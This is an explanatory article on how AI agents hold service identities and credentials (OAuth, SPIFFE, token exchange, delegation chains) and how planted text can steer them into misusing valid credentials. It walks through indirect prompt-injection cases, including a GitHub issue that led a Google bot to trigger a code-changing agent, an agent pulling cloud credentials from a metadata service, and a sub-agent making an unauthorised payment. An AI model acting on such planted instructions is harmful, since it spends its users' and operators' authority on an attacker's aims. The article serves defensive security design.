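# Service identities of AI agents and the misuse of their credentials through manipulated inputs

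## How an AI assistant comes to hold credentials

An AI assistant is a program built around a language model, which by itself can only take in text and produce more text. Companies connect the model to other systems so that it can look up an order or send an email, and people usually call the combination an *AI agent*. These systems, such as a mail server or a payment system, accept a request only with proof that the sender may make it. Whoever deploys an agent therefore has to give it its own accounts, keys and tokens, or let it use those of the people it works for.

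A *service identity* is the account or verifiable name by which other systems recognise a program. A *credential* is what the program presents to prove that identity or a permission. Companies have long issued both to ordinary software, where the familiar danger is theft. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a conventional service account runs a stable program against resources fixed in advance, whereas an agent chooses its actions while it runs, partly based on text that other systems return. This adds another danger, because someone who can write some of that text may be able to steer what the agent does with its credentials without obtaining them.

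A hypothetical company's support assistant reads email from customers and searches an index of internal documents. It can also look up customer records, send email and issue refunds. This combination is ordinary. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* gives account lookups and refunds for lost orders as examples of what a developer might connect to a model. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote with agencies from four other countries, includes a risk scenario with an agent that sorts support tickets and retrieves account information, alongside agents for billing and refunds.

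### One request, from message to result

Suppose a support employee types, "Deal with the message from customer 4417 about the missing parcel." The software around the model, which engineers call the *harness*, adds this request to a longer text, the *prompt*, and sends that to the model. The prompt also contains the company's standing instructions, the conversation so far, and a description of each tool that the model may use. A *tool* is any operation in another system that the developer has made available, such as "look up a customer". According to OpenAI's guide, the tool descriptions go into the system message, the part of the prompt that carries the developer's instructions, and count towards the prompt's length and price like any other text.

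The model then responds either with an answer in prose or with a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and the values to use with it. In the example, the first call might ask for the latest email from customer 4417. According to *How tool use works*, documentation from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the model never runs anything on its own. The harness takes the values from the call, carries out the operation and sends the output back to the model with everything that came before, so the customer's email becomes part of the prompt. The model may then request the customer's record, the refund policy, a refund and a reply to the customer, one after another. The loop ends when the model responds without asking for another tool, or when it hits a limit. One short sentence from an employee can therefore set off operations in several systems, none of which the employee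 individually specified.

The model writes only "look up customer 4417"; the surrounding software adds the credential when it sends the request. The model therefore doesn't need the credential in its prompt, but developers have not always kept the two well apart. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company rebuilt its hosted service for agents. At first, all the parts shared one container, an isolated environment on a server, so code that the model wrote ran alongside the credentials. An attacker who got a planted instruction to the model could have it read the credentials from its environment. The attacker could then use them to start new sessions without restrictions.

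In the new design, the tokens for external tools sit in a vault that the model's code cannot reach. When the model calls one of these tools, a separate proxy program receives the call with a session token, fetches the matching credential from the vault and contacts the outside service. The harness never handles the credential either. For code repositories, the service uses the repository's token while setting up the environment and builds that token into the connection, so the agent can then fetch and upload code without handling the token.

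Using a proxy to attach the credential protects well against theft. By itself, it does not protect against a call that the model should not have written, because the proxy attaches the credential to that call as it would to any other.

The developer decides how much of a tool call the model writes. OpenAI advises against having the model fill in values that the software already has. For example, if the order number is known from an earlier step, the refund tool should have no field for it, and the code should supply the number. OpenAI recommends this to reduce the model's work, but it also helps with security, since text in the prompt cannot change a value that the model does not write.

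Some tools run outside the developer's systems. Anthropic runs the code for web search and web page fetching on its servers, and a single request may lead to several searches before the developer's software receives any response. When that happens, text from the open web can reach the model and influence its next call before the developer's software can inspect it.

The customer database receives a well-formed request with a valid credential, but the request does not normally include the email or document that led the model to write it. Surapani and colleagues attribute this difficulty to a separation of roles, in which the component that chooses the action, the user who asked for the task, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be distinct. In conventional applications, a permission check can usually tie an operation to a logged-in user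 or a particular transaction. In an agent, several steps of planning and reading may lie between the user's instruction and the request the database receives.

### Identity and permission

*Authentication* establishes who or what is making a request. *Authorization* determines whether that requester may do what it is asking to do. People often confuse the two, and with agents this confusion is harmful. The support assistant may prove its identity to the payment system, but that doesn't establish whether customer 4417 is owed a refund. Surapani and colleagues also conclude that a model's choice to call a tool is not an authorization decision. Something outside the model still has to decide whether to allow the action.

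A *service account*, one of several kinds of service identity, is an account that an administrator creates for a program instead of a person, with whatever permissions the administrator attaches. An *API (application programming interface) key* is a secret string that a program sends with its requests to another program's interface. The key works for anyone who has it. The receiving service cannot distinguish the intended agent from an intruder with a copy of the key, or detect when the agent is acting on planted text.

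*OAuth* is a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without handing over the password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (IETF, 2021), a draft from the body that writes internet standards, gives the example of a printing service that needs a customer's photos from a photo-sharing site. The customer logs in at a server that the photo site trusts, and that server issues the printing service an *OAuth token*, a credential for this access only. The token has a limited lifetime and one or more *scopes*, which are named permissions such as reading files or sending mail. *OAuth 2.0* (Hardt, 2012) defines the version now in use. Its successor was still a draft in September 2026, when Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2026) published the sixteenth revision of *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*.

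OAuth improves on sharing passwords, but its ordinary scopes are coarse. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a scope for sending email, which does not specify the recipient or the task. A token with that scope allows the support assistant to reply to customer 4417, but it also allows the assistant to email her record to a stranger.

### How internal documents reach the model

A model's training data is unlikely to include a particular company's refund policy, and the policy may have changed last week. Developers handle this with a *retrieval pipeline*, often called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A *crawler* copies the text of the company's documents from wherever they are kept, and an *index* stores it in short, searchable pieces. When a question comes in, a *retriever* finds the pieces that match it best, and the harness puts them into the prompt before the model writes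 its answer.

The crawler and the assistant usually log in separately. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a pipeline of this sort, and AWS's *Create a service role for managed Amazon Bedrock Knowledge Bases* lists the permissions the crawler needs. The crawler runs under its own role, which can read the company's storage. For documents in outside services such as SharePoint, Confluence or Google Drive, the role can fetch a stored login from a secrets manager. The assistant needs none of these permissions. According to AWS's *Set up permissions for a user or role to create and manage knowledge bases*, a role that only searches needs just the permission to retrieve from one particular knowledge base, so the assistant may never open the original file store.

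Keeping the two logins separate limits what either can do if something goes wrong with it. But it also means that the index contains copies of documents that had different readers in the original store, and the original store no longer controls access to those copies. If the crawler could read the personnel files, anyone who can question the assistant can in effect read them too, unless the developer copies the access rules to the index. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes how the company's engineers did this for a customer with sensitive documents. Their crawler could read only the SharePoint sites that an administrator had individually opened to it. It recorded which users and groups had access to each document, and every search filtered the results by the user's identity. An employee who loses access to a document in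 SharePoint can still get its contents through the assistant until the crawler next runs. Microsoft's customer accepted a bounded delay.

The search may also involve more than one identity. Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search* explains that whether a protected document appears in the results depends on both the calling application's role and a token for the user. Some earlier preview versions returned every document when an application presented its own key without a user token, so a developer who forgot the token could expose the whole index. Microsoft changed this in November 2025, and protected documents now stay hidden when the token is missing.

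An assistant that connects to more systems usually needs more logins. *Mind the Boundary* (2026), an account of connecting agents across projects on Google's cloud, notes that retrieved snippets and their original documents can need different access settings. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a government agency's technical-support assistant whose database connector uses a read-only account. A second check rejects any command that would change data, and the agency has humans execute the commands. An assistant that issues refunds lacks that last protection when it does so.

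All of these settings control who may read a document, regardless of who wrote it. Someone who can save a file in a folder that the crawler visits can get text into the model's input without an account on the assistant.

### Prompt injection

A model may follow instructions contained in the text it reads. On 12 September 2022, the programmer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" for this kind of attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Riley Goodside had demonstrated one the day before by asking GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to translate a passage into French. The passage contained a contrary instruction, and the model followed that instead, even when Goodside's prompt warned that the passage might contain tricks.

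Willison traced the problem to developers building prompts by writing instructions and adding the user's text to the end. He compared it to SQL injection, an old attack in which a website visitor enters text in a form and the database runs it as a command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database does not run the data as a command. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but by April 2023 he thought it would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how models worked at the time. More than two years later, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, took much the same view in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, arguing that models enforce no boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

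In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker types instructions into the assistant, while in *indirect* prompt injection the attacker plants them in content that the model reads while doing a task for someone else. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it against Bing's chat assistant, code-completion tools and their own test applications. The attacker can put the text on a web page and wait for a search to retrieve it, or email it to a mailbox that an assistant processes. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening system to approve it. To attack the support assistant, an attacker needs only the company's support address. The employee who gave the task may be honest, and every credential may be valid and in its proper place.

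Security engineers reason about such cases with a *threat model*, a description of what needs protection, who might attack it and what those attackers can already do. The threat model in Surapani and colleagues includes users who overstep their authority, insiders who hand out overly broad credentials, and outsiders who control only the content that a tool returns. It assumes that the AI model is unreliable at judging what it is allowed to do, but not that it is malicious. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a system's *attack surface* as the set of points on its boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. A *trust boundary* is a place where data or requests pass between parties that deserve different degrees of trust, so a check belongs there.

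The support assistant's inbox lies on such a boundary. Permission to read the inbox brings text from strangers into the prompt from which the model writes its next call, and that call may be a refund. An administrator reviewing the assistant's permissions could miss this risk, because reading an inbox sounds harmless compared with issuing refunds.

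## What a service identity is and what it proves

A service identity is a name that an administrator or a platform assigns to a deployed program. Other systems can check the name with a credential, and they attach permissions and log entries to it. When the support assistant requests a refund, for example, the payment system looks up the assistant's service identity among its accounts, applies the permissions it finds there and writes the name into its log. The name has meaning only within a domain, such as one company's cloud account, where somebody decides what it refers to.

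A service identity is separate from the user's identity, which belongs to the employee who typed the request about customer 4417 and stays the same whichever program she uses. It is also separate from the model's name, such as Claude or Gemini. Many companies run the same model, so the payment system could not sensibly base a permission on its name. The credential can be replaced without changing the service identity. The company can issue a new key every hour while the identity keeps its permissions and its history in the logs.

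*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the *agent*, a configuration with its system prompt and tools, from the *workload*, the process currently running on a machine. Commonly used credentials identify a workload or an account, but rarely the configuration.

### The kinds in use

The crudest arrangement is an API key that several programs share. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post about identity practices for agents, states that such keys do not prove identity. The caller could be any of the programs that share the key, a developer who once set one of them up, or someone who found the key in a configuration file or a log, where, according to NIST, keys are often left unprotected. The key works until somebody revokes it, which may not happen for years. Companies still use shared keys widely. Otsuka and colleagues cite industry figures in which only 21.9%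 of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys.

A service account for each agent is better, since the log then shows which agent's account made a call. How much the call proves depends on how the company keeps the credential. If developers can download the account's key file, anyone with a copy can use it, possibly for as long as the account exists. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026) reports that Google advises giving each agent its own service account and a signing key that a hardware security module generates and never releases. An intruder cannot copy that key, but one who controls the agent can still get signatures from the module. The account lasts until an administrator deletes it, so it usually remains through many versions of the agent.

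A *workload identity* does away with the stored secret. The program receives a credential only after other software has checked where and how it is running. The best-known standard for this is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), and SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* explains how SPIRE, an implementation of the standard, carries out the check. For the support assistant it would go like this:

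1. An administrator registers the assistant with a central SPIRE server. The entry pairs a name, such as "support/assistant" within the company's domain, with properties that the running program must have, for example a particular user account on the operating system.
2. A SPIRE helper program on each machine proves to the server which machine it is on. On Amazon's cloud, the helper typically hands over an identity document from Amazon, and the server asks Amazon whether the document is valid.
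3. The server gives the helper an identity of its own and sends it the registration entries for that machine. The helper generates keys for the programs listed there, and the server signs the matching certificates.
4. The assistant's program asks the helper for its identity over a local connection. The helper gets the caller's process number from the operating system and uses it to look up the properties of the process.
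5. If the properties match an entry, the helper hands over the certificate and its private key. The assistant can now prove its name to the customer database, which checks the signature on the certificate.

The assistant presents no password or key in the fourth step. SPIFFE's specification, *Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone*, deliberately omits both, so developers have no secret to store next to the code. A valid certificate proves that a process with the registered properties, on a machine the server recognised, received this name. According to SecureW2's *Workload Identity*, certificates last an hour by default and the token version of the same document lasts five minutes, so a thief has little time to use a stolen one.

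However, any other process with the registered properties gets the same identity, so a careless entry can give that identity to programs the administrator did not intend to include. SPIFFE also relies on whoever runs the machine to isolate its workloads well enough that a malicious one cannot steal another's credentials.

Cloud platforms also create accounts that the customer never asked for. The security company XM Cyber describes Google Cloud's *service agents*, which are accounts, not AI agents. Google's services use them to reach a customer's resources, and they often receive broad permissions across a whole *project*, the unit in which Google groups those resources. A call from such an account proves that something inside the platform's service made it. Several AI agents may share the account if the customer has not chosen another one for them, and so may any other code that manages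 to run in the same place. The account's tokens expire, but the platform issues new ones as long as the service is in use.

Finally, an employee may lend the agent her own login, either by giving it her password or by running it on her laptop under her account. NIST describes this as a common pattern. The login proves to the receiving system that somebody or something holds her password or an open session, and the system logs her actions and the agent's under one name. She and every tool she has lent the login to can use it until she changes the password or ends the session. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) calls for replacing this kind of impersonation with tokens that name the user and the agent separately.

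### Tokens that work only for their sender

API keys and ordinary OAuth tokens are *bearer* credentials, which anyone who holds them can use. A *sender-bound* token also requires a second secret. Under DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), an extension of OAuth, a program generates a private key and a matching public key, and the server that issues the token ties it to the public key. With every later request, the program sends a short statement of the request's type, destination and time, signed with the private key. The receiving system checks that the signature matches the public key tied to the token, so someone who copies the token out of a log cannot produce the signature needed to use it.

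WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments), a group of standards that the IETF is still developing, applies the same idea to requests that pass through several programs. A pair of SPIFFE certificates can secure the connection between two programs. But if the assistant's request goes through a gateway that opens a new connection, the customer database receives only the gateway's certificate. A WIMSE proof token travels with the request. Otsuka and colleagues explain that each use of the token needs a new signature over details of that request, so the database can still verify the original sender.

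Sender-bound tokens defend well against theft and the replay of captured tokens, but they do not help when the agent itself sends the wrong request. The same is true of the proxy that attaches credentials from a vault.

### Whose words shaped the call

The same limit applies to every identity described so far. A shared key or a lent login does not even establish which program is calling. A well-run service account or a SPIFFE certificate can establish that, but the SPIFFE check ends before the assistant reads its first email, and none of the properties the check examines change when a stranger's text enters the prompt. In Otsuka and colleagues' terms, current mechanisms authenticate the container but not the content. Logins for people have the same gap, since a password cannot prove that nobody has deceived the employee who typed it. This suggests that a better credential will not close the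 gap. Agents are more exposed to it, though, because many of them take in text from outsiders in nearly every task.

In Google's refund demonstration, the source of the advice on signing keys, a customer with a $149 order tells a support agent to refund $10,000. The agent signs every change it makes to the refund database, and the database verifies the signature before accepting the change. If an intruder later changes a $149 refund to $10,000 directly in the database, the signature no longer matches and an audit raises an alarm. But the signature is valid if the customer persuades the agent to write the $10,000 itself, so Google adds a gateway outside the model that enforces fixed limits on transactions.

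An outsider can also get a trusted account to post a command. The Hacker News' *Google Deletes 3 ADK AI Workflows After Malicious GitHub Issue* (2026) describes such a case in the public code repository of Google's Agent Development Kit. One agent read every problem report, which anyone could file, and posted an analysis from a bot account. A second agent, which could change code, started work when an owner, member or collaborator posted a certain command in a comment. Researchers at Pillar Security showed that a report's text could lead the first agent to post that command. Because the bot was a collaborator, the command started the second agent. The researchers were then able to run code on the build machine and extract the bot's token.

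The check had worked as designed, since the comment did come from the bot. Google deleted the workflows, and there is no evidence that anyone outside the research attacked them. Pillar recommends separate identities for the bots, narrower permissions, and a start signal that untrusted text cannot produce. Cloud credentials issued to a workload can be misused in the same way. In Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access*, the researchers gained editing rights over an entire Google Cloud project by combining an instruction planted in another public report with a leaked credentials file and a faulty list of permitted tools.

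### Hard cases for the definition

Suppose the company keeps the model but rewrites the system prompt, turning the refund assistant into a sales assistant. SPIFFE defines a workload as one piece of software with a particular configuration and a single purpose, so by that definition the sales assistant is a new workload and should get a new name. But SPIRE issues a new name only if an administrator registers one, and the prompt is not normally among the properties it checks. If the prompt is stored in a database, the process looks the same to SPIRE as before and receives the old name, which still carries permission to issue refunds.

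South expects companies to add details such as the model and its version to an agent's identity token. Otsuka and colleagues mention a *hash* of the system prompt, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the prompt does. These details would reveal a new configuration, but they would not reflect an email that the assistant reads an hour later.

A hundred copies of the assistant doing the same job count as one workload and share one name. The company usually wants this for permissions, but it makes investigation harder. Otsuka and colleagues write that workload identity can distinguish running copies, but this seems to overstate what SPIRE's ordinary set-up can do. The helper program gives out certificates from a cache, so two copies on one machine may present the same one, and the payment system's log will not show which copy had read the planted email. To find out, the company has to give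 each run its own identifier and record it with every call.

The most awkward of these cases is a sub-agent that lives for ten seconds. If it runs as a separate process with registered properties, it can have its own identity, but the default certificate remains valid for almost an hour after the sub-agent has gone. In its August post, NIST complains that companies often deploy short-lived agents without making their credentials and permissions equally short-lived. The sub-agent may also be only a second conversation with the model inside the same program. The operating system then runs one process, and SPIRE cannot give the sub-agent a separate name. The sub-agent is part of the parent's service identity, whatever the developer calls it, and planted text that reaches it can make it use the parent's permissions unless the harness restricts the sub-agent.

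### Two cases from Google's cloud

Companies use Google's Dialogflow CX to build chatbots for their customers. *Rogue Agent* (2026), published by the security company Varonis on 7 July, describes a flaw in the service's Code Blocks feature, which lets developers add their own Python code to a chatbot. Within a project, all chatbots that used Code Blocks ran this code in one shared environment, which Google managed and customers could not inspect. That environment also contained the file that prepared each block for execution, and any block could overwrite it. Someone with permission to edit one chatbot could therefore replace the file, and the replacement would run for every other chatbot in the project that used Code Blocks. It could read conversations and post messages, including requests for users to re-enter their passwords.

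Users would still have seen the right chatbot's name while somebody else's code wrote the messages. SPIFFE assumes that workloads are isolated, but in this environment they were not, and separate names for the chatbots would not have helped. The attack did not involve the model. The Hacker News (2026) points out that it required a malicious insider or a compromised developer account, so a stranger on the internet could not have carried it out. The environment also exposed a token for one of Google's own service accounts, but that account had few permissions. Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025, Google completed the fix in June 2026, and neither company knows of a real attack.

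INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12952* (2025), an entry in a public register of vulnerabilities, describes a related Dialogflow flaw that involved the platform's default account more directly. Developers who could edit a chatbot's webhooks (its connections to outside programs) could set them to log in with the default account's token, which extended the developers' permissions from one chatbot to the whole project. Google fixed the flaw in February 2025.

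Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI agents, gave its agents a default account with much wider permissions. *Double Agents*, a report by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a malicious agent that the researchers deployed (covered in The Hacker News, 2026). The agent had a tool that queried the *metadata service*, an internal address where programs on a cloud machine can get credentials for the account they run under. The service returned the default account's credentials.

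The researchers could use these to read everything in the project's cloud storage and to download restricted software belonging to Google. The default token's scopes also covered Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, but the account lacked the further permissions needed to open them. If the support assistant had run under this account, it could have read every file the company stored in that project, though it needed only the refund policy.

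Unit 42 wrote and deployed the malicious agent itself, so the experiment shows what the default account could access but does not establish that a planted email could have produced the same result. Google changed the deployment process, described the accounts more fully in its documentation and advised customers to replace the default with their own service account. When XM Cyber reported two other ways to take over highly privileged service agents on Vertex AI, Google replied that the services were "working as intended". Customers who want an identity with fewer permissions therefore have to set it up themselves.

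### Whether existing standards are enough

NIST has argued throughout 2026 that identity for agents should build on existing standards. In the February concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to apply OAuth, SPIFFE and several other standards to agents inside enterprises. They left basic questions open, including whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or change with each task. They asked for advice on preventing prompt injection and limiting its damage, and listed the tracking of prompts and data sources as an area of interest. They put retrieval-augmented generation out of scope, so the project would not cover an assistant that only searches documents, though one that retrieves text and then acts on it seems to fit the paper's description of an agent.

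The August post was firmer. It described the problems with agents as the same ones that had troubled identity management for decades, such as shared credentials and overly broad access, and it called the established standards the foundation for whatever comes next. In October, Booth (2026) and three colleagues set out ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. They include giving each agent its own accountable identity and keeping what it is allowed to do separate from what it decides to try. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten.

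Otsuka and colleagues want identity for agents to be designed from first principles rather than extended from systems designed for people. They list five gaps that they think engineering alone will not close, including verifying an agent's intent and accountability when one agent delegates to another. Some readers who commented under NIST's August post agreed, although several were promoting their own products or designs. The concept paper drew around 650 responses. In a talk reported in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, NIST's Ryan Galluzzo said that more respondents favored evolutionary standards than revolutionary ones.

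South takes a middle position, which fits the evidence better than either extreme. Existing standards work well when one organisation controls both the agent and the systems it uses, as with the support assistant. They fall short when agents cross between organisations, partly because SPIFFE depends on knowing and controlling the machines a program runs on. Otsuka and colleagues' assessment is compatible with this, since they rate SPIFFE and WIMSE as ready for use in authentication and find the serious gaps in delegation and in what an agent does after it has logged in.

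A new identity system probably would not solve the problem of planted text. Otsuka and colleagues discuss a proposal to include a hash of the model's parameters in its identity, so that any change to the model would invalidate the identity. But a planted email does not change the parameters, and Otsuka and colleagues accept that none of the newer techniques they survey can verify whether an attacker has manipulated an agent's reasoning.

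## Whose authority an agent uses: its own, its user's, or the overlap

An employee who asks a support assistant for a customer's record rarely has the same permissions as the assistant's service account. Which permissions apply depends mainly on the credential the assistant presents and how the receiving system handles it. Developers often choose that credential for convenience, without treating the choice as a decision about permissions.

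Suppose the assistant's account can read ten folders of company documents and the employee can read four. Three folders are on both lists, and the reply to customer 4417 needs only one of them, the folder with the refund policy. The *effective authority* of a call is everything it can do once the permissions of agent, user and task are combined. Let A be the agent's permissions, U the user's and T those the task needs, with ∩ for the overlap between sets.

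| Arrangement | Effective authority | Folders within reach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses its own account | A | 10 |
| The agent impersonates the user | U | 4 |
| The user delegates to the agent | A ∩ U | 3 |
| Delegation limited to the task | A ∩ U ∩ T | 1 |

If the assistant uses its own account, the employee can ask it about seven folders that she cannot open herself. If it impersonates her, it loses access to those seven but gains one, perhaps containing her pay slips, that no administrator gave the assistant's own account access to. Impersonation reaches fewer folders here only because this employee has few permissions, and a finance director's login might reach far more than the assistant's account does. The overlap contains only the folders that both the assistant's account and the user can open, so it can never be larger than either set.

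Microsoft applies the overlap rule to *delegated permissions*. Its *Develop delegated permissions strategy* gives the example of an application with permission to update every employee's profile. An ordinary employee who runs it still cannot edit a colleague's profile, because the employee's own permissions also apply. According to Microsoft's *Understanding delegated access*, a call fails if either the application or the user lacks the necessary rights. Microsoft also offers *application permissions*, which give the application everything the permission covers, regardless of the user's own permissions.

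Microsoft lets an agent work on behalf of a user, under a service identity, or under a user account created for the agent. That account may have its own mailbox and may look like an employee's, but the agent acts on its own behalf, so its effective authority is A.

T is the hardest set to specify. An instruction such as "triage these tickets" states a goal, and Surapani and colleagues note that the model has to infer the operations from it, which leaves the surrounding software with nothing precise to enforce. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, add that the plan is often incomplete when the user delegates authority, since the agent may have to read one document to learn which other document it needs. A limit set at the start can therefore be too narrow to finish the job or too wide to protect much. Zhou and Zhang distinguish a *grant*, which passes part of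 the user's authority to the agent under stated conditions, from an *approval*, in which a person confirms a sensitive operation or extends the grant. With approvals, T can start small and be enlarged during the work.

### Token exchange

The token with which the employee signed in to the assistant is usually not one that the customer database should accept. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, define a standard way to trade one token for another, called OAuth token exchange. For the support assistant, it could work like this:

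1. The employee signs in, and the assistant receives a token that identifies her.
2. The assistant sends this token to the company's authorization server as the *subject token*, together with an *actor token* that identifies the assistant. It also names the system it wants to call and the scopes it wants.
3. The server validates both tokens and applies the company's policy. The subject token may contain a "may_act" entry, which names a party that is allowed to act for the employee, and the server can compare this with the actor token.
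4. The server issues a new token for the customer database. The token gives the employee as its subject and the assistant in its "act" entry, short for "actor".

If the assistant sends only the subject token, the new token names only the employee. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation, because the database cannot distinguish the assistant from her. The server may still restrict the token's scope or lifetime, so impersonation should provide at most U, and a carefully configured server will provide less. With the "act" entry, the assistant keeps its own identity and acts as her representative, which is delegation.

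The "act" entry identifies the assistant but does not calculate an overlap. In the worked examples in RFC 8693, the impersonation token and the delegation token each carry the same scopes as the user's original token. To get A ∩ U, the authorization server has to limit the scopes to those both parties hold, or the database has to check both names against its own rules. The standard leaves such policy to each deployment.

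An assistant can also request more authority than it needs. A single request for read and write permissions at the customer database and the payment system covers both permissions at both systems, even if the assistant only needs to read from one and write to the other. Companies also cannot assume that every system handles the "act" entry in the same way. McGuinness (2026), in the draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, says that existing specifications define no consistent way to represent delegated actors across different types of token.

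### Okta's salary test

Okta, which sells identity management software, tested what can happen when the server doesn't take the user's permissions into account. Okta's *An AI agent is not a service app* (2026) describes a pay assistant connected to a finance system with three scopes: reading one's own salary, reading every salary and changing salaries. Charlie, an engineer, was allowed to read only his own salary. Alice, who plans compensation, was allowed to read everyone's, and Bob, the chief financial officer, was also allowed to change them.

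Okta set up the same agent in two ways and made three increasingly broad requests for each person. In one version, it registered the agent as a *service app*, the usual registration for conventional software, and the agent obtained its tokens through token exchange. Charlie's agent requested and received permission to read every salary in the company, including the chief executive's, and then to change salaries as well. Alice's agent also received permission to change salaries.

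In the other version, the agent had its own identity and used Cross-App Access, a method that Okta helped write. With this method, the authorization server checks the permissions of both the user and the agent. The server refused all three of those requests. Bob's requests succeeded in both versions because he was entitled to everything he asked for.

The decoded tokens still name the user, although Okta explains the failure by saying that the user drops out of the calculation. The token that allowed Charlie's agent to read every salary has Charlie as its subject and no "act" entry. It therefore has the form of an impersonation token, but it carries permissions from the service app that Charlie does not have. A developer who sees the right employee's name in a token therefore cannot conclude that the employee's permissions limited it.

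The second version was also stricter than the formula A ∩ U. When Charlie's agent asked to read his own salary and everyone else's in one request, the server refused the whole request instead of issuing a token for the part he was entitled to.

Okta sells the arrangement that passed, and it chose the test and ran it on its own server. The published tokens are good evidence that one plausible configuration of token exchange grants too much access. They do not show that token exchange has to, because RFC 8693 allows the server to check Charlie's entitlements before issuing a token, and Microsoft's delegated access rejects a call when the user lacks the rights. The test also covered only the issuing of tokens. A finance system that checked Charlie's group itself could still have refused the agent, though one that relied on the token's scopes would have returned the salary data.

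### A chain of two sub-agents

The assistant may pass part of its work to other agents. Suppose it hands the case of the missing parcel to a claims agent, which asks a tracking agent to trace the parcel. The employee and the assistant have four operations in common: looking up customers, reading delivery records, emailing customers and issuing refunds. The claims agent needs only to read delivery records and issue refunds, and the tracking agent needs only to read delivery records. Authority should therefore shrink from four operations to two and then to one.

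Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, writes this rule as

S(pᵢ) = S(pᵢ₋₁) ⊓ S_role(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the party at step i of the chain, S(pᵢ) is its scope, and S_role(pᵢ) is the scope that its job allows. Each scope lists permitted resources, types of action and classes of data, along with forbidden combinations of actions. The symbol ⊓ combines two scopes into one that permits only what both permit and forbids every combination of actions that either forbids. No agent further down the chain can drop a restriction, provided that software outside the model does the calculation.

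The list of forbidden combinations covers a case that the overlap alone misses. A ∩ U may include permission both to read confidential documents and to send external email. An agent could then read a confidential document and email its contents to a stranger, with each call permitted.

Two other papers propose limits on passing authority along. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) distinguishes full delegation, in which the agent acts for the user without constraints, from delegation of only part of the user's authority. It also limits how many times the agent's authority can be passed on. With a limit of one, the assistant could bring in the claims agent, but the claims agent could not pass its authority to the tracking agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests requiring separate permission to pass permissions on, because an agent that is good at a task may be a poor judge of which other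 agents to trust.

In practice, authority often fails to shrink as it passes from one agent to the next. Muruaga points out that recording a chain of agents does not narrow their authority. Token exchange can record the whole chain by nesting "act" entries, with the tracking agent outermost and the assistant innermost. But RFC 8693 requires the receiving system to base its decision only on the token's main contents and the current actor; earlier actors are listed only for information. If the tracking agent's own account has broad permissions, the payment system will not refuse a refund just because an earlier agent lacked the right to issue one.

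Restrictions also get lost when one agent describes the task to another. Surapani and colleagues describe a case where a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the user authorised only reading, and the sub-agent makes the payment with a valid credential. The payment system can verify who called it but not whether the original task allowed payments.

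Popular software for building agents does little to prevent this. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examined three frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and the authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. They ran LangGraph with a script in place of the model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the MCP specification. By default, none of the frameworks met any of the paper's eight requirements, which include narrowing permissions at each step and making decisions outside the model. MCP did better because its tokens are short-lived and work for only one server, but it also has no rule for narrowing authority from one agent to the next. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that the frameworks do not claim to be authorization systems. Developers have to add these controls themselves.

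The same paper includes a simulation of 2,000 random delegation scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, each a combination of a tool and a resource. When all agents shared one bearer token, a compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 actions in every scenario. Dantuluri and Sundi then added a *broker*, a program that issued a new token at each step and checked every call. Each token covered only the sub-task, expired quickly and worked only for the agent that received it. With these changes, a compromised sub-agent could reach 1.5 actions on average.

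These two numbers follow largely from how the simulation was built. A token that covers every system can reach every system, and 1.5 is the average size of the tasks that Dantuluri and Sundi generated. They put more weight on how the numbers change as a company adds systems: the second stays the same, while the first keeps growing. They did not test the broker with a live model, and both work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. Their findings about the frameworks are more informative, and they cite a separate audit by Mellafe Zuvic that reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph.

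Narrowing the tracking agent's permissions also does not make its output safe. The agent can only read delivery records, but if a courier's web page contains planted text, it may repeat that text in its report to the claims agent, which can issue refunds. Muruaga's threat model therefore treats messages from sub-agents as untrusted.

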